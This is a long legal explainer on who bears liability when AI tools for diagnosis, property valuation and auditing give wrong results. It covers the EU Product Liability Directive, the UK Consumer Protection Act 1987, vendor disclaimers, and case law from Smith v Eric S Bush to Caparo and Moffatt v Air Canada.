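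### What the new EU Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product.

The Directive makes the manufacturer liable, meaning whoever develops the product or sells it under their own name. If a vendor builds another company's defective model into its tool, the patient can claim against both companies. A hospital that develops a tool for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, but a professional who only uses someone else's tool does not. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. The adviser remains liable for mistakes in the letters, but under the ordinary liability rules rather than the Directive.

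Only a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company, can suffer damage that the Directive covers. An insurer that has paid for someone's treatment may be able to take over that person's claim. The Directive compensates for:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
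- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

If one of these kinds of damage occurs, the claimant can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as lost earnings.

The recitals (explanatory passages at the front) of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) add two limits. One is that pure economic loss does not by itself create liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any losses themselves. The Directive would therefore not give such a customer a claim for the lost money.

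The other limit is that information is not "to be considered a product". The recital's examples are the content of media files and e-books, and mere source code. The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled similarly under the old directive in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

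A vendor will have the weaker argument when it says that "no tumour" is information, like the newspaper's advice about horseradish. The same recital names AI systems as products and says that software can cause damage through its execution. Diagnostic tools do little except produce information, so the vendor's reading would exclude much of the medical software that the Directive appears to cover. A wrong result can probably make a program that analyses a patient's scan defective, but an error in a doctor's article probably doesn't make the app that displays it defective. A general-purpose chatbot that answers a medical question is harder to classify, and the Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

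### Proving the defect

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Directive doesn't use the three American categories. The court considers what the public can legitimately expect, not what the particular patient expected. It also considers how the vendor presented the tool, how people could be expected to use it, and whether it keeps learning after release.

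Warnings protect vendors less than they do in America. Under the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. A vendor that knows tired radiologists tend to accept its suggestions therefore has to account for that tendency. It also can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to the radiologist's error, because a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The text contains no learned-intermediary rule.

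The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, and to present it in a form she can understand. The court has to protect trade secrets, but they don't automatically excuse the vendor from disclosure.

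A court must presume that the tool was defective if the vendor fails to disclose the evidence, if the tool breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the defect is established and the damage is the kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

A further presumption applies in complicated cases. If the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link even after disclosure, she need only show that it is likely. Under the recitals, machine learning can be a source of such difficulty, and a claimant need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make her case hard to prove. The vendor can rebut all these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge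 of the time, unless the country has removed that defence.

### The tumour and the valuation

Suppose a hospital in Munich uses a tool that its vendor put on the market in 2027. The tool marks a woman's mammogram as clear, the radiologist agrees, and a year later another scan finds a tumour that has spread. She is a natural person, and the spread of the disease is a personal injury, so she can claim for it and for the resulting financial losses.

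The vendor would still have two arguments. It would say first that it didn't cause her cancer. That is true, but under the Directive, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and the recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. She would need to show that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference. The vendor's better argument is that no test finds every tumour. A single miss doesn't show that the tool was less safe than the public could expect, and neither does the existence of a better product. Evidence that the tool missed far more tumours than the vendor had promised, or that an update had made it worse, would be much more persuasive.

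If the £500,000 valuation had been made in Munich, the lender would have no claim under the Directive because it is a company. A private buyer who relied on the figure and overpaid would be a natural person, but could not claim either because the loss would be purely economic. More fundamentally, the Directive defines a defect as a lack of safety, not unfitness for use, so a valuation tool that is regularly 25% out may not be defective even if it is useless.

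The answer can depend on the type of harm, even within the same profession. If a building-inspection tool failed to report a loose balcony that then fell on the buyer, the Directive could apply.

### Where the Directive is in force

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December, a date corrected in May from 9 December. Older products stay under the old directive. The new one could still cover some older software, because its recitals treat a substantial update, or a substantial change caused by an AI system's continuous learning, as making a new product available.

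Among the large member states, Germany is ready. Januschewsky reports that its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and that the official gazette published it on 27 October. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), in late summer Italy, the Netherlands and Poland had draft laws, France was at an early stage, and Spain had made no known public progress. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law. Sweden's government has proposed applying its new law from 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late, and a parliamentary committee backed this in November (Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026)).

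Delay matters because a directive binds governments, not private companies. A patient in a country that has missed the deadline can't enforce the Directive directly against a vendor. She can ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and she may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. Even in Germany, the first cases will have to settle many questions. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will need to decide when a software error justifies compensation at all.

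### The UK's older Act

The UK left the EU before the new Directive was adopted and still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987. *Transposition Time* (2025), by the law firm CMS, lists Northern Ireland among the places that still had to adopt the new rules, so the law there may come to differ from the law in England.

The Act defines a product as goods or electricity. It was written for physical things, and English judges have been reluctant to treat software by itself as goods. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a Court of Appeal judge suggested that a disk containing a program is goods but the program alone is not. The case was about a sale and his remark wasn't binding, but it fits the UKJT's view that the Act generally covers AI only when it is built into a physical product.

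A patient's legal position can depend, oddly, on how the hospital gets the tool. If a hospital in Leeds buys a scanner with a diagnostic tool built in, and the tool misses a patient's tumour, she may have a claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. If the hospital sends the same scan to the same tool over the internet, she probably has to prove negligence.

The Act defines a defect much as EU law does, as a product being less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, but a professional's involvement may give the vendor more protection. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a patient sued over a hip implant that had fractured. The High Court considered the information the manufacturer had given surgeons relevant to whether the implant was defective, and the claim failed. A vendor could rely on its warnings to radiologists in the same way. English claimants also lack the Directive's new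 presumptions, though they can already obtain much evidence through ordinary disclosure.

The Act doesn't cover the lender's purely financial loss either. In 2025 the Law Commission began a review of the Act, including how it should treat software and AI, and aimed to consult the public in the second half of 2026. Extending the definition of a product to software would help the patient in Leeds, but it wouldn't help the lender unless Parliament also extended the Act to pure economic loss, which even the EU chose not to do.

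## Do the vendor's disclaimers hold?

The vendor will probably rely on its own terms to defend against any claim. How much the terms help depends mainly on who is suing and what kind of harm they suffered. A clause that defeats a surveying firm's claim may not protect the vendor against an injured patient. A lender that never saw the clause isn't bound by it, though the lender may have no claim anyway.

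### What vendors put in their terms

HouseCanary, an American company, sells automated valuations of houses. Its *Standard Terms For Enterprise License* is for firms whose licensed appraisers use HouseCanary's software to write appraisals. Its *Product Terms of Use* (2024) covers its products more generally, including its AI chatbots. Together, they contain all the usual kinds of clause.

| Clause | HouseCanary's version | Effect on a customer's claim |
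|---|---|---|
| No professional advice | The products are general business information, not real estate, legal or other professional advice | Helps the vendor argue that it never took on a professional's duty |
| No warranty | The software comes "as is", and nobody guarantees the results | Removes promises about quality that the law might otherwise imply |
| Duty to verify | The customer must evaluate all AI output for accuracy | Makes an unchecked error partly or wholly the customer's fault |
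| No indirect loss | No liability for indirect or consequential loss, including lost profits | Removes some kinds of loss from the claim |
| Liability cap | $25,000 for appraisal firms, 12 months' fees under the general terms | Limits the damages for whatever is left |
| Indemnity | The customer covers certain claims that other people bring against the vendor | Moves the cost of those claims to the customer |

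The exclusion of indirect loss may protect a vendor less than it expects. English courts have usually taken "indirect or consequential loss" to mean only unusual losses that depend on special circumstances. A surveyor who has to compensate a lender for a bad valuation could argue that this loss is an ordinary result of a bad valuation tool. An American court might well treat the same loss as consequential.

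Some of the clauses seem inconsistent with the product's purpose. HouseCanary lets only licensed appraisers use its appraisal software, but tells them in its terms that nobody should rely on the appraisals "for critical decision making". Its general terms allow customers to use its products to facilitate a mortgage loan, which most lenders would consider a critical decision. The same terms require customers to evaluate every AI output but forbid using the products to "analyze or gather information about their features, content, or functions". The ban is presumably aimed at competitors, but read literally, it could also stop a surveyor from comparing a year of the tool's figures with actual sale prices, which would be one of the best ways to check it.

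The indemnity could cost the customer more than the cap saves the vendor. Suppose an appraiser using the general terms passes on a figure without checking it, and the lender sues HouseCanary. The appraiser has broken the promise to evaluate the output, so it must cover HouseCanary's damages and legal fees, and the cap does not apply to indemnities. HouseCanary, for its part, covers only claims that its products infringe someone's intellectual property. The enterprise terms give appraisal firms broader protection, because HouseCanary also covers claims arising from its own breach or gross negligence. But they exclude claims arising from the customer's breach of a contract with someone else, and a lender suing its appraiser would probably allege a breach of their contract.

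Medical and legal vendors use similar language. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, says its service is no substitute for a qualified professional's clinical judgement. EBSCO's *Terms of Use for DynaMed, DynaMedex, Dynamic Health, DynaMed Decisions* is more informative because it tells doctors something they can act on, that licensed medical professionals have reviewed the published content but not the output generated for the user. Thomson Reuters' *Additional Terms for Services with Generative AI Skills for TAAP*, which covers tax software, forbids customers to present any output as the work of a human, so an accountant who passes off an AI draft as their own may be breaching the vendor's terms as well as misleading the client. Compliance platforms commonly add that only auditors issue reports.

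### The chimney in Norwich

The leading English case on a professional's disclaimer is *Smith v Eric S Bush*. Jean Smith wanted to buy a house in Norwich with a mortgage from the Abbey National building society. She paid the society £36.89 for a valuation, and it hired the surveyors Eric S Bush to carry it out. Her application form and the surveyors' report both stated that the surveyors accepted no responsibility to her. The report valued the house at £16,500 and said it needed no essential repairs. She bought it for £18,000 without getting her own survey.

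Eighteen months later, bricks from the chimneys crashed through the roof into the main bedroom. The surveyor had noticed that the chimney breasts on the floor below had been removed, but had not checked whether anything still supported the chimneys. The trial judge awarded Smith just under £4,400.

The House of Lords heard her case with *Harris v Wyre Forest District Council*, in which a young couple had bought a £9,000 house with a loan from their council. The council's valuer missed serious settlement in the building, and one builder later quoted £13,000 to make the house safe. The couple had never seen the valuation but assumed from the loan offer that the valuer had found nothing badly wrong. The form they signed said the council accepted no responsibility for the value or condition of the house.

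Without the disclaimers, both valuers would plainly have owed the buyers a duty of care. They knew that around 90% of buyers relied on the lender's valuation, and the buyers' fees paid for the work. The harder question was whether the disclaimers removed that duty. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and can exclude liability for other loss only if the exclusion is reasonable. The Court of Appeal had decided in *Harris* that the disclaimer stopped any duty from arising, so there was no liability to exclude and the Act didn't apply.

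The Lords unanimously rejected this reasoning. They pointed out in *Smith v Eric S Bush (a firm)*, reported in Estates Gazette, that the Act also covers notices that exclude the duty itself. Lord Griffiths called for a "but for" test, in which a court asks whether there would have been a duty but for the notice and, if so, whether it is fair to let the defendant rely on it. Without this test, any business could avoid the Act by denying its duty rather than its liability.

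It was for the surveyors to prove that their disclaimer was reasonable. Lord Griffiths listed four things that a judge should always consider:

1. Bargaining power. Smith had no real chance to object to the disclaimer.
2. Other sources of advice. She could have paid for her own survey, but buyers of cheap houses often can't afford to pay twice for the same service.
3. The difficulty of the task. Noticing and following up a visible defect is elementary work for a surveyor.
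4. The practical consequences, including insurance. A surveyor can insure against the loss of a modest house and spread the cost through fees, whereas an uninsured buyer could be ruined.

He also thought it mattered that Smith had in effect paid for the valuation. The disclaimer failed, and so did the one in *Harris*.

The surveyors' barrister had argued that the notice was clear and prominent, that buyers' solicitors should explain it, and that without it valuers would face more claims, write gloomier reports and pay more for insurance. Lord Templeman did not accept that any of this justified putting the risk of a surveyor's carelessness on the buyer. Clear wording is therefore not enough when the reader has no practical alternative. Estates Gazette reports that in a later case, brought by a Mr and Mrs Beaton, a judge applied Lord Griffiths's factors and again refused to let the defendants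 rely on a disclaimer.

The Lords did not rule out all disclaimers. Lord Griffiths expressly left open the position for industrial property, large blocks of flats and very expensive houses, whose buyers might be expected to commission their own survey. He also thought that an adviser might reasonably limit or exclude liability when "breathtaking sums of money" depended on the advice and adequate insurance was impossible to get. In *McCullagh v Lane Fox* (1995), an estate agent told the buyer of an expensive house that its plot was nearly an acre, when it was about half that. The Court of Appeal upheld the agent's written disclaimer, partly because the buyer had every opportunity to check.

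A buyer in Smith's position would now rely on the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which replaced the earlier rules for consumers. Under that Act, a notice is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the business and the consumer to the consumer's detriment. Her case would almost certainly end the same way as Smith's. A home buyer who pays to use a valuation tool directly also has more specific rights. EM Law (2026), an English law firm, notes that digital content sold to a consumer must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described, and that a contract can't take these rights away.

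### When both sides are companies

The 1977 Act still applies between businesses. It requires a vendor to justify an exclusion of liability for negligence, and most exclusions in the vendor's written standard terms. The court considers what the parties knew when they made the contract, not how bad the outcome was. If the term caps liability at a fixed sum, the court must also consider the vendor's resources and whether the vendor could have bought insurance.

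In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), a computer retailer claimed about £5.5 million over a software system that failed to perform. The contract excluded liability for indirect loss and capped other liability at the price the retailer had paid, roughly £105,000. The Court of Appeal upheld both terms because the two companies were experienced, had similar bargaining strength and had negotiated over the price and terms, and because the retailer used similar exclusions with its own customers.

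By contrast, the vendor's liability cap failed in *St Albans v ICL*, discussed earlier on whether software is goods. ICL supplied software that overstated the number of people in St Albans who would pay a local tax, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. ICL's standard terms capped its liability at £100,000. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable because ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance, it could not justify the figure, and the council had little room to bargain. The Court of Appeal agreed but reduced the damages. The case is a good guide for valuation tools because the software's only fault was to produce a wrong number on which the council relied.

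Vendors sometimes try to avoid the reasonableness test by making the customer agree to a statement of fact. Under the doctrine of contractual estoppel, a party that agrees in a contract that something is true can't later deny it, even if it was false. EM Law suggests that a customer who acknowledges that some AI output will be inaccurate may be unable to sue over inaccurate output. Such an acknowledgement probably works for ordinary errors, because it describes the product accurately.

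A disclaimer based on an agreed fact is less likely to hold when that fact is untrue. In *First Tower Trustees v CDS* (2018), landlords told a prospective tenant that they knew of no environmental problems at a property, then failed to correct this after learning about asbestos. The lease stated that the tenant had not relied on any such statement. The Court of Appeal treated this clause as an exclusion of liability for misrepresentation and found it unreasonable. A court could do the same if a vendor makes surveyors agree that they never relied on its accuracy figures.

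The Act's controls may not apply if a foreign law governs the contract. HouseCanary's enterprise terms, for example, choose Texas law and send disputes to arbitration in San Antonio. To rely on the Act, an English firm that accepted such terms from an overseas vendor would have to show that the choice of law was wholly or mainly meant to avoid the Act, and might have to argue this before an arbitrator abroad.

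### Claimants who saw the notice, or never did

A surveyor who accepts the vendor's terms has a contract with the vendor. Smith had signed a form containing the surveyors' disclaimer but had no contract with them, so English law treated the disclaimer as a notice rather than a contract term.

Where the Act does not apply, a notice can prevent a duty from arising, as the bank's "without responsibility" heading did in *Hedley Byrne*. *Smith* limits this defence, but some notices can still affect whether a duty arises, despite the "but for" test. In *IFE Fund v Goldman Sachs* (2007), an investor lent money to a company after reading an information pack from the bank that arranged the deal. The bank had warned readers that it had not independently verified the contents, and the Court of Appeal held that it owed the investor no duty of care over them.

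The cases seem to differ in whether the notice truthfully describes what its author did. Goldman Sachs had left the checking to others. Eric S Bush had inspected the house and given a professional opinion, then denied responsibility for it. A vendor that labels a figure "computer estimate, no inspection, condition not considered" is doing roughly what the bank did. The label won't help much if the complaint is that the vendor carelessly loaded the wrong data, because it includes no warning about that.

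Some vendors address their notices to anyone who might read the valuation. Cotality, the Australian arm of the company formerly called CoreLogic, states that an automated estimate "must not be relied upon as a professional valuation" and excludes liability for any loss "suffered by the recipient". If the recipient is a bank, the notice has a good chance of holding in England, because a bank can pay for a full valuation and knows what an automated estimate is. A family buying a cheap house would have a much better argument that the notice is unfair.

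The lender in the main example probably never saw the vendor's terms. They are part of the vendor's contract with the surveyor, and a contract can't normally take away an outsider's rights. HouseCanary's statement that it has no liability "to any third parties" therefore doesn't bind those who haven't agreed to it. The terms can still affect the claim as evidence that the vendor expected surveyors to check its figures, but a vendor that told lenders something different could hardly use them this way.

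### American controls

The main American rules on disclaimers are in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on the sale of goods that nearly every US state has adopted. Courts have often applied Article 2 to software licences. They are more likely to treat a tool that customers use over the internet as a service, which Article 2 generally doesn't cover, but they also tend to enforce clear disclaimers between businesses under ordinary contract law.

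Section 2-316 lets a seller exclude the implied warranty of merchantability (roughly, that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose), but the seller has to use the word "merchantability" and, in a written contract, make the exclusion conspicuous, which is why American terms so often switch to capital letters. Selling something "as is" usually excludes the warranty too. An express promise is harder to disclaim. If a contract promises that nine valuations in ten will fall within 5% of the sale price and also disclaims all warranties, the promise generally still binds the seller.

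The same figure is harder to enforce if it appears only in a brochure. Under HouseCanary's enterprise terms, the written agreement replaces all earlier statements, so section 2-202 of the Code may stop the customer from treating the brochure as part of the contract. An appraiser who cares about accuracy would be safer with the figure in the order form.

Section 2-719 lets the parties agree that the customer's only remedy is a refund, a repair or a fixed sum. If that remedy "fails of its essential purpose", for instance because the vendor promised only to fix faults and never fixed them, the customer gets the Code's ordinary remedies back. The parties can also exclude consequential loss unless doing so is unconscionable. Such an exclusion is presumed unconscionable for personal injury from consumer goods, but not for commercial loss.

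Broadly, a term is unconscionable if it is extremely one-sided and the other party had no meaningful choice about accepting it. Businesses rarely prove this. In *Mortenson v Timberline* (2000), a construction company used Timberline's software to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. A bug made the bid $1.95 million too low, and the company won the contract. The licence limited damages to the fees paid for the software. Washington's Supreme Court enforced the limit, even though Timberline had already found the bug and given some other customers a corrected version. An American appraiser who sued over a wrong valuation would have to explain why their case was different.

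Law outside the Code also limits disclaimers. In New York, for example, a clause can't protect a company from liability for gross negligence. The state's highest court applied that rule in *Sommer v Federal Signal* (1992) to an alarm company whose dispatcher had ignored signals from a burning skyscraper. It described gross negligence as conduct that shows reckless indifference to the rights of others. HouseCanary exempts gross negligence and wilful misconduct from its liability caps. If a vendor knew that it had loaded the wrong floor areas for a whole district and kept selling the figures, the appraiser would have a good chance of recovering more than the cap. American and English courts generally won't let a party exclude liability for its own fraud.

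None of these contract terms is likely to block an injured patient's claim against the vendor. Under the Restatement on product liability, a seller's disclaimer does not bar an otherwise valid claim for personal injury caused by a new product.

### Article 15 in the European Union

Under Article 15 of the EU's new Product Liability Directive, neither a contract nor national law can limit or exclude a producer's liability to the injured person. This ban has no reasonableness test and no exception for small companies. The directive covers injury and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. Product Law Perspective advises companies not to assume that terms that work in commercial agreements will have any effect on injured end users. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 contains a similar ban.

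So if the hospital in Munich accepted a cap of one year's fees, the vendor could not use the cap against the woman whose tumour the tool missed. But Article 15 protects only her, so after paying her, the vendor might demand an indemnity from the hospital under their contract. The Directive also allows a company that builds another firm's software into its product to waive its right to recover from that firm, if the firm was small when it put the software on the market. The injured person can still sue either of them.

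Purely financial claims depend on national law, which can be stricter than English law. German courts also review standard terms between businesses and generally don't let a company limit its liability for breaching a core duty to less than the typical, foreseeable loss. A cap of one year's fees in a German valuation vendor's standard terms would therefore be at considerable risk of being held invalid.

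### Disclaimers and sales claims

HouseCanary tells potential customers that training its models on decades of transactions brings it closer to "an accurate prediction of the sales price". In a submission to the US housing finance regulator, HouseCanary (2022) recommended standards for using automated valuations "in lieu of appraisals", though it accepted that unusual properties may still need a traditional appraisal. These statements are hard to reconcile with terms that tell customers not to rely on the results for critical decisions. A court may dismiss general praise as advertising, but a specific accuracy figure is a statement of fact. *First Tower* suggests that an English court would look closely at any clause disclaiming such a figure.

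*Moffatt v Air Canada* did not test a disclaimer, though people often cite it as proof that disclaimers fail when a company's chatbot gives bad advice. After their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a refund within 90 days, but it also linked to a page with the correct rule, that they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,630 and applied within the week, and the airline refused.

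In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024), the airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced a copy of them. The tribunal member held that it had therefore failed to prove a contractual defence, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The tribunal's view that Moffatt did not need to double-check the chatbot also helps consumers more than professionals, because a surveyor is supposed to check an automated figure.

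DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", at one point for $36 every two months. It promised "ironclad" demand letters and quoted praise that seemed to come from the *Los Angeles Times*. According to the Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the praise came from a high-school student's article on a site for young people's writing. The company had not hired lawyers to test its legal features, and its staff had never tested the quality of most of them. A person who wanted to sue for assault could describe the incident only in a short phrase, and received a half-page letter.

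DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, as ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports. The FTC's final order, approved in January 2025, required it to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim. According to the FTC's letters to commenters on the case, the ban extends to claims that an online service can perform any professional service like a human.

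A vendor can't contract out of this kind of action, because the regulator never agreed to its terms, and small print at the end of a contract doesn't correct a misleading headline. But the order compensates subscribers for what they were sold, so it did little for anyone who lost a lawsuit because of a bad letter. Private claimants can't sue under the FTC Act, so a lender or surveyor misled by a vendor's advertising would have to use state law or, in England, the law of misrepresentation.

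### Are vendors right to disclaim?

Vendors have a respectable case. They sell one tool to thousands of customers at a price that doesn't reflect the value of each house or the danger to each patient. EM Law notes that a supplier can't anticipate every customer's needs, and a vendor can't see whether a surveyor has visited the house or typed in the right floor area. The surveyor knows the property, deals with the client, sets the fee and normally carries insurance. HouseCanary's *Agent Attestation* requires estate agents to promise, among other things, that their insurance is sufficient for their use of the company's valuation information.

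The price argument also came up in *Smith*. After an earlier case made a valuer liable to a buyer, Abbey National began to offer buyers a choice between a valuation without liability and a report with it. The report took the valuer no extra work but cost £100 more for a £20,000 house and £200 more for a £200,000 one. Few people chose it, which a vendor could cite as evidence that customers prefer a cheap product with no protection. Lord Griffiths thought that insuring the risk would really cost far less than those sums, and that it was better for all buyers to pay slightly more than for one to lose everything.

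His reasoning works less well for software. A careless surveyor usually gets one house wrong at a time, whereas a bad update could overvalue thousands of houses in a week. A vendor exposed to all those losses might be unable to buy enough insurance, and that is close to the situation in which Lord Griffiths would have allowed a limit. This is a good argument for capping liability, but not for excluding it entirely or for setting the cap at a year's fees when the vendor could have insured for more.

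The argument about knowledge also supports holding the vendor partly responsible, because the vendor knows more about the tool, even though the surveyor knows more about the house. A fair contract would leave the surveyor responsible for things like the floor area and the state of the roof, and the vendor responsible for its data and testing. Standard terms tend to make the surveyor responsible for both.

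### The surveyor's £12,000 cap

Suppose English law governs the surveyor's contract in the main example, and the vendor carelessly loaded the wrong floor areas for the postcode.

The vendor's statement that its tool doesn't give professional advice probably won't defeat the surveyor's claim. The vendor can reasonably use it to warn that no valuer has looked at the house, but the surveyor's complaint is about data the vendor was paid to provide. A court would probably ask whether it is reasonable for the vendor to exclude liability for handling that data carelessly, and a complete exclusion would be hard to justify.

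The cap is more likely to hold. A national surveying firm that negotiated its contract would be in much the same position as the retailer in *Watford*. Even a sole practitioner is an insured professional who should have known about the cap before buying. The practitioner's best arguments would be that the vendor offered take-it-or-leave-it terms, that every competitor had a similar cap, and that the vendor's insurance was far above the cap. Those facts resemble *St Albans*. A vendor could answer most of these arguments by offering a higher cap for a higher fee, provided the price was realistic.

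A very low liability cap is risky for the vendor. An English court that finds a cap unreasonable can't replace it with a fairer figure, so the cap fails and the vendor is liable for all the loss the surveyor can prove. A vendor with a defensible cap of £250,000 may be safer than one with a cap of £12,000.

The indemnity could still undo a surveyor's success. In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that the 1977 Act's ban on excluding liability for negligently caused death did not apply to a clause that passed the cost from one business to another, because the victim's family would still be compensated. A vendor could use similar reasoning to defend a clause that makes the surveyor pay if the lender sues the vendor, so the surveyor should read that clause at least as carefully as the cap.

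## To whom do auditors and certifiers answer?

The surveyor in the example works for the lender, who relies on the figure. Auditors and certifiers usually work for the company they check. A company pays an accounting firm to audit its accounts, and a manufacturer pays an inspection body to certify its products, but shareholders, banks and patients rely on the results. This gives auditors and certifiers a reason to please the company, and leaves most of the people and businesses relying on their work with no contract to sue on.

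A company can sue its auditor, but the directors who would decide whether to sue may have falsified the accounts themselves. Courts have therefore had to decide when a third party can sue instead.

### Thirty-two copies of a balance sheet

Fred Stern & Co borrowed heavily to import rubber. In February 1924 its accountants, Touche, Niven, certified a balance sheet showing a net worth of about $1.07 million, when the company was actually insolvent. They gave Stern 32 numbered copies. They knew Stern would show these to banks and other creditors, but didn't know which ones. A lender called Ultramares saw one copy, made Stern a series of loans, and lost money when Stern went bankrupt the following January.

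The fraud was crude. A junior accountant from the audit firm had totaled the unpaid customer invoices in the ledger at $644,758. An employee of Stern then added another $706,843 by hand, all of it for invented sales. The junior included the new figure, assuming that somebody would verify it later, and apparently nobody did. The 17 invoices behind it had no shipping numbers. The auditors had other reasons for suspicion. They had found errors of about $304,000 in an inventory figure of $347,000, and had learned that Stern had pledged the same invoices to several banks at once.

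In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court overturned a jury's award of $187,576 to Ultramares for auditors' negligence. The court accepted that the audit could be called negligent but held that the auditors owed Ultramares no duty to be careful. Chief Judge Cardozo feared that such a duty would expose accountants, for a single blunder, to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He thought that lawyers who give opinions on bonds would be the next to face such liability, and that so large a change was a matter for the legislature.

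He had to distinguish *Glanzer v Shepard* (1922), in which the same court had held public weighers liable to a buyer of beans for certifying the wrong weight. The seller had ordered that certificate for the buyer's use, so informing the buyer was the "end and aim of the transaction". Stern, by contrast, had ordered its balance sheet for its own general use.

The auditors did owe strangers a duty not to deceive them, and Cardozo ordered a new trial on the fraud claim. A jury could infer fraud from gross negligence, since an auditor who certifies something without any real basis is pretending to know it. The firm replied that it had checked a sample of about 200 invoices. Cardozo thought sampling was probably fine for ordinary entries but did not justify accepting an entry that had appeared in the ledger without any support. A jury might find that the auditors "closed their eyes to the obvious,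 and blindly gave assent". The firm was also responsible for its junior staff's work.

American states still disagree about who can sue an auditor for negligence. New York now allows a claim if the auditor knew that a particular person would rely on the report for a particular purpose, and did something that linked the auditor to that person. Many states use section 552, which can protect a limited group. New Jersey's Supreme Court protected anyone who might foreseeably rely on an audit in a 1983 decision, but the legislature reversed that in 1995. The Berkman Klein Center's *Economic Harm* quotes a Massachusetts court that refused, for the reason Cardozo gave, to protect "every reasonably foreseeable user" of an inaccurate audit report.

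### The purpose of a company audit

In England, the House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990) by considering the purpose of an audit. Fidelity, a maker of electrical goods, reported disappointing profits in May 1984, and by June its shares had fallen from 143p to 63p. Caparo started buying them and had taken over the company by October. It then alleged that Fidelity's accounts, which Touche Ross had audited, showed a profit of about £1.3 million when the company had lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords assumed that these allegations were true and decided only whether the auditors owed Caparo a duty.

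A company whose share price has halved is an obvious takeover target, so Caparo argued that the auditors should have expected a bidder to read the accounts. The House of Lords held that even a high probability of this was not enough to give the auditors a duty of care to a bidder. Parliament required the audit so that shareholders as a body could judge how the directors were running the company and act if necessary, not to help people decide whether to buy shares. Caparo was already a shareholder when it bought most of its stake, but as a buyer of more shares it was in the same position as any other investor.

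Lord Bridge used the example of a 1951 case in which accountants showed a company's accounts to a man they knew was thinking of investing £2,000. He invested it, then put in another £200 after two months with the company. Lord Bridge adopted the view that the accountants owed him a duty over the £2,000 but not over the £200, because they had prepared the accounts only for the first decision.

He also thought that shareholders seldom need claims of their own. If an auditor fails to notice that a director is stealing, the company has lost the money and can sue the auditor. This reasoning is convincing for theft, but it is little help to someone who has overpaid for shares, because the company hasn't lost anything by the sale.

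A bank can try to bring itself within the rule by telling the auditor in advance that it will rely on the report for a particular loan. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Bannerman Johnstone Maclay* (2002), a Scottish judge let a lender's claim go ahead, partly because the auditors had known about the lender and had not disclaimed responsibility to it. To guard against such claims, UK audit reports now routinely state that the auditor accepts responsibility only to the company and its shareholders as a body.

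### The councils and the AAA rating

Investors who relied on a credit rating did win in Australia, against the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P). In 2006 the bank ABN Amro created an investment that was in effect a bet on the price of insuring companies' debts, made with up to 15 times the investor's money. To sell it, the bank wanted S&P's highest rating, AAA, which required the investment to fail in fewer than 0.728% of simulated runs.

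The account of the rating by Jagot (2012), in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, suggests that S&P misused its model in several ways. S&P adapted the model from the bank's own. The bank told S&P that the relevant prices had an average volatility of 15%, when the true figure was about 28%. S&P could easily have calculated this but never did. It also assumed that a period of unfavourable prices would last one year. If it had assumed two, the product would not have kept its AAA rating.

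By October 2006 S&P had decided that 15% was too low. It still rated the next batch of notes AAA without modelling them, because it treated them as a copy of the previous batch. One of its analysts called the ratings "analytical bs at its worst". Thirteen councils in New South Wales bought about A$16 million of these notes through a financial services company, LGFS, and got back less than a tenth of their money in 2008.

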